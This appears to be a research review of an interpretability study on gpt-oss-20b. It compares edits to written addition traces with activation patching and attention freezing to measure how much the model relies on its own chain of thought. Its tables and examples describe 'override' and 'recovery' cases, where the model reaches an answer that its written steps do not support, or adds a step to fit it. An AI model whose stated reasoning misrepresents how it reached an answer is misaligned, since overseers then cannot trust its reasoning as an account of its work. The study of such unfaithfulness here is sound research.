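On the lookup puzzles, text edits redirected the answer more often than patches did. Kang and colleagues found the reverse in three-digit addition, where changing a number in the trace often left the next step unchanged, while patching the same number in the middle layers usually altered it. They conclude that a text edit can change how gpt-oss-20b computes, which makes the edited step look less important than it is in an undisturbed run.

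The manuscript is Daniel Kang's master's project. Its header also marks it as submitted to COLM 2026, a language modeling conference scheduled for October 6 to 9 in San Francisco (COLM, 2026), but it may not have been accepted. The researchers plan to release their code only after the review.

### Editing one number in a fixed trace

Each of the 256 traces starts by splitting the second number, as in 204 + 443 = 204 + 400 + 40 + 3. It then works out three sums and states the total twice, after "So the sum is" and after "output only". In the first experiment, the researchers changed one of a step's input numbers and recorded the next number the model predicted. If they changed 604 to 704 at the start of the second sum, for example, the counterfactual number would be 744.

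The model gave the counterfactual number 39.3 percent of the time on average across the three sums and the two statements of the total, and 21.1 percent of the time for the second sum. Its probabilities show that it was often computing both numbers at once, so counting only its top choices understates the altered number's influence.

After "So the sum is", the model only has to copy the result of the last sum. When that result was altered, the model copied it about half the time and otherwise wrote the original total. It could have got the original total by adding again, because "644 + 3" still appears just before the altered result. The experiment therefore doesn't show, as Kang and colleagues infer, that in at least half of the cases the model had determined its answer independently of the trace.

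In the second experiment, they made such edits at 12 positions in each trace and let the model finish freely, which produced 3,072 continuations. Two annotators sorted 60 of them, all from the same five sums, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the whole set.

| What the model did after the edit | By hand (%) | Claude (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: acknowledged the error and fixed it | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Follow-through: carried the error into a wrong total | 3.3 | 11.7 |
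| Recovery: added a step that made the altered number fit the right total | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Override: carried the error forward, then stated the right total anyway | 13.3 | 6.0 |

In one recovery, an edit had put 252 + 500 where 252 + 100 belonged, and the model subtracted 325 to reach the right total. In one override, it calculated 598 + 3 = 601 and then gave the sum as 901, the correct total. Kang and colleagues count recovery and override as justification, because the model steers toward an answer that the written steps do not support. They count correction and follow-through as reasoning, with a reservation about correction. The model could produce the same words whether it detected that 204 + 400 is not 704 or that the altered line doesn't lead to a total it already holds.

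The final answer changes only when the model follows through on the edited reasoning, so a test that measures only that answer would count even the model's corrections as evidence that the trace hardly matters.

### Two copies of the same number

The first experiment changed only one of the two copies of each intermediate sum. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues tried other combinations for the second sum. The rates below are averages over all 256 traces, with 204 + 443 as the example:

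| Text before "+ 40 =" | What the edit changes | Counterfactual next sum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 204 + 400 = 704, 604 | First copy | 9.4 |
| 204 + 500 = 704, 604 | First copy, and 400 here and in the opening split | 19.5 |
| 204 + 400 = 604, 704 | Second copy | 21.1 |
| 204 + 500 = 604, 704 | Second copy, and 400 here | 52.7 |
| 204 + 500 = 604, 704 | Second copy, and 400 here and in the opening split | 58.8 |
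| 204 + 400 = 704, 704 | Both copies | 100.0 |

The question is still 204 + 443 in every row, and the last row contains an obvious arithmetic error, but the model continued from the altered number every time. The final answer shows the same pattern. Altering only the last statement of the total never changed it, while altering both statements changed it 99.2 percent of the time.

Kang and colleagues read the low rates as evidence that the model works out the intermediate sum from the question whenever the copies disagree. They add 19.5 and 21.1 percent, attribute the remaining 59 percent or so to the question, and call this a clear case of justification. But the rates come from separate edits and can't be added. Changing the copies separately gives 9.4 and 21.1 percent, while changing them together gives 100 percent. The low rates also apply only when the copies disagree, which they don't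 in an undisturbed trace. When the copies agree, the model follows them even when they contradict the question.

The 100 percent result depends on the fixed text, though. In the prewritten trace, a comma follows the altered sum and the text continues, so the model cannot write a correction. When the model continued freely, it often wrote one immediately, as in "112 + 100 = 812? Wait".

### Patching the number at different layers

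The third experiment patched the second copy one layer at a time instead of editing it. Patches in the lowest layers mostly left the original number in place, as the text edit had. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the counterfactual number, and patches in later layers mostly failed to. Failures near the top of a 24-layer network are expected, but the early ones are harder to explain.

According to Kang and colleagues, the lowest layers compare the altered number with the text before it and store the result in the hidden state at that position. Later tokens then rely less on that position. A state copied in at layer 12 comes from a run in which the number was right, so it contains no sign of a mismatch. The network could detect an edit this way even if the model could not report it, and the models Napa and colleagues tested were poor at reporting edits.

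A mid-layer patch also leaves the original states unchanged below it, and the model might detect errors when later tokens attend to those states. To check, the researchers patched every layer up to a given one, which removed the original states. The success rate rose at about the same depth as before. They conclude that the decisive change happens at the altered position itself, around layers 4 to 6.

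Both results could also arise because a copied state may carry more than the number, as with the stored total in the opening example. The source question differed from the target question only in the hundreds digit of its second addend, so in a run on 204 + 543, the state at the second 704 could already contain the next result, 744. A state from a low layer is less likely to contain it because fewer layers of computation have come before, so success would rise with depth whether or not the network marks edits. A source run on 204 + 521 would again distinguish the explanations.

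### Holding attention at its normal pattern

The fourth experiment does not have this problem because it takes only the attention weights from other runs. These weights determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The researchers recorded them on 20 other additions with unaltered traces, then edited the second copy in the 256 test traces and imposed the recorded weights. The values that the weights combined still came from the edited run. This method is possible because each position plays the same role in every trace.

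| Attention weights in the edited run | Counterfactual next sum (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1 |
| From undisturbed runs on other sums | 73.3 |
| From edited runs on other sums | 14.7 |

The last row controls for the possibility that the model copied whatever number it found only because weights from another problem don't fit the current numbers. Both sets of weights have this mismatch, but only those from undisturbed runs raised the rate. The edit must therefore have shifted attention, and that shift seems to explain most of the edit's weak effect on the next sum.

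The control does not rule out that the frozen attention weights make the model depend on the trace in a way it does not in normal runs. In a normal run, the model might read 604 from the trace, also compute the next sum from the question, and fall back on the second route if the two disagree. Freezing attention would disable that fallback. The 73.3 percent would then come from a model without its fallback, and the control could not reveal this because its weights come from runs in which the fallback had already acted.

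The edit to both copies is better evidence against this objection than anything in the attention experiment, because the model was free to redirect attention and still followed the altered number every time. The written sum therefore seems to determine the next one as long as the trace is consistent. Some of the remaining disagreement is about wording. Attention always depends on the input, so one could also describe a single procedure that uses a written number when its copies agree and relies on the question when they don't. On that description, editing one copy triggers a branch of the mechanism without changing the mechanism, but the test still underestimates how much the model normally uses the number.

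The result is clearest for the second sum. At most other steps, control weights from undisturbed runs also raised the rate, usually by less. At the first sum, the control weights made the model produce near-random numbers. At "So the sum is", both sets of weights lowered the rate. Kang and colleagues suggest that mismatched weights damage every route, and that the model still produces the original total because more routes lead to it. If so, damage favors the original total, so it cannot easily explain a rise to 73.3 percent.

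They also searched for the mark itself, using a direction in the hidden states that makes a model backtrack more. They took this direction from earlier work and treated it as a stand-in for doubt. Subtracting it at layer 12 raised the counterfactual rate from 21.1 to 56.6 percent, adding it lowered the rate, and random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But on average, edited states contained no more of this direction than unedited ones. Subtracting the direction can apparently make the model rely more on a number, but edits don't appear to reduce that reliance by adding it. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

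With a plain prompt that doesn't ask for stepwise addition, the same model again showed a window of effective layers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed text edits much more often, which Kang and colleagues attribute to its training on math problems. Its traces are also laid out differently, which could contribute to the difference.

### Other ways an intervention can mislead

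Kang and colleagues relate their finding to several known problems with interventions on neural networks. One is self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues described in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When a pathway is disabled, a backup does the same job, which makes the pathway look less influential than it was. In the addition traces, by contrast, a small error is enough to make the model switch routes, and the new route changes whether the written steps explain the answer.

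Redundancy, as in an OR gate, makes influence look too small even without self-repair. The two copies of 604 are an example, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses the general case. In an early example from language models, Leo Gao in 2023 added a number between −3 and +3 to an intermediate step in arithmetic word problems, and some GPT models still reached the right answer, according to *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*. Macar and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in text, where a deleted thought often returns a few sentences later.

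Incomplete removal has the same effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes a unit of the trace by setting the attention it receives to zero and scaling up the remaining attention. But later parts of the trace were already computed using that unit, so they still contain information from it. The paper acknowledges that its approximation neglects these second-order effects.

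Patching can also exaggerate a representation's influence. Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024) that changing a representation that normally has no causal effect on the output can activate a dormant pathway and change the output. Something like this may have happened in the lookup puzzles, where copying states to a random position outside the steps still redirected about one answer in nine.

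Removing text can also exaggerate its influence. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the removed part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the apparent dependence on the removed text was dependence on the format of the reasoning. The content also had some influence, since keeping the first half of the original text moved decisions back toward those made with complete reasoning.

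An intervention can also push hidden states outside their normal range, a problem Grant and colleagues examine in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). This can make the measured influence too high or too low, probably depending on the scoring. If the abnormal states merely disrupt the output, a loss test overstates influence because it counts the disruption as influence, while flip-to-target scoring tends to understate it because it counts the disruption as a failure.

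### Why edits score higher on lookups and lower on addition

Both kinds of test can miss steps that the model uses, but for different reasons. The earlier formula for recovery from edits extends to patches. Let $u$ again be the share of steps that the model uses, and $r$ the share of those in which it rejects the edited text. If a patch fails to replace the old information in a share $m$, then

$$\text{edit rate} = u(1-r), \qquad \text{patch rate} = u(1-m)$$

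$$\text{edit rate} - \text{patch rate} = u(m-r)$$

Text edits score higher than activation patches when patches miss an effect more often than the model rejects an edit, and lower when they miss one less often. This comparison ignores any extra information in a patched state, which would raise the patch rate. The explanation that follows is inferred from differences between the two experiments, which neither group varied directly.

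Rejection seems rare on the lookup puzzles because the altered name appears once in the trace, the prompt contains facts about it, and the required format doesn't allow a written correction. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could therefore redirect 88 percent of the answers by editing. Patching was harder because the names differed in length and the lowest layers still held old information, so $m$ was probably larger than $r$. In the addition traces, three-digit numbers line up one to one, which keeps $m$ small. But the altered number appears a few tokens after an intact copy of the original, so $r$ is large.

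A model can reject a step only if it has another source for the right value. In the addition problem, the question supplies one, and gpt-oss-20b can probably recover the partial sum without writing anything. To recover from a false fourth step in a lookup chain, the model must repeat four lookups without writing them down. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers some support from multiplication. Replacing an intermediate value often changed the result as expected, but one type of failure came from a shortcut the model had learned, usually for products in which one number is 0 or 1, which are the easiest to compute without the written value. Jia and Mu likewise found that Gemma carried errors forward more often on tasks that were harder for it.

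Ease of recalculation can't be the whole explanation. When both copies changed, the 256 sums were just as easy to recalculate, yet the model followed the edit every time. Being able to recover the right value makes it possible for the model to use that value, but some other factor must determine whether it does.

In the fixed traces, the error "204 + 400 = 704" did not stop the model by itself, even though it is easier to recognize as false than a wrong name in a list of invented ones. A conflict between two copies mattered more. When the model could write freely, a false sum often led to a correction, so how much an obvious error matters may depend on whether the test lets the model respond to it in words.

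The choice of layer affects the size of the gap and perhaps its direction. On addition, patches below layer 5 of 24 mostly failed. On the lookup puzzles, patches after layer 4 of 36 did slightly better than those after layer 8, so early patches don't always do badly. This fits the idea that the lookup edits left little for the early layers to detect, although layer numbers in different models don't correspond exactly. A researcher who patched only near the top of gpt-oss-20b could have concluded that, on addition too, patches show less influence than edits.

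*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which also tested addition, found a clear effect from the text but not from patches. It gave two versions of a model their own and each other's traces for 100 additions. Ten traces from the version with less post-training ended in a wrong answer. The other version repeated the wrong answer on seven of these and gave the right one on three. Two attempts to transfer information about carried digits by patching had no clear result, though the paper says this does not show that the information was absent. So patches do not always have a larger effect than edits on addition tasks. The experiment also supplied complete traces instead of changing one number, so no intact copy of an earlier trace remained to contradict them.

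The most direct test would be to have the lookup model write each name twice, once as the result of one step and once as the start of the next, and then to edit only the second mention. If conflicting copies cause the rejections, the edit rate should fall below the patch rate. On addition, editing both copies already gives an edit rate of 100 percent, so patching cannot do better.

Interventions that don't introduce false statements should differ less in their results. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted single steps, replaced them with filler, paraphrased them, or replaced their activations with an average over ten unrelated traces. None of these methods gives the model a wrong number to reject, and their outcomes were highly correlated for every combination of model and dataset. A high correlation doesn't rule out one method having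 larger effects throughout, and deletion and filler did generally disturb the later hidden states more than paraphrasing and activation replacement.
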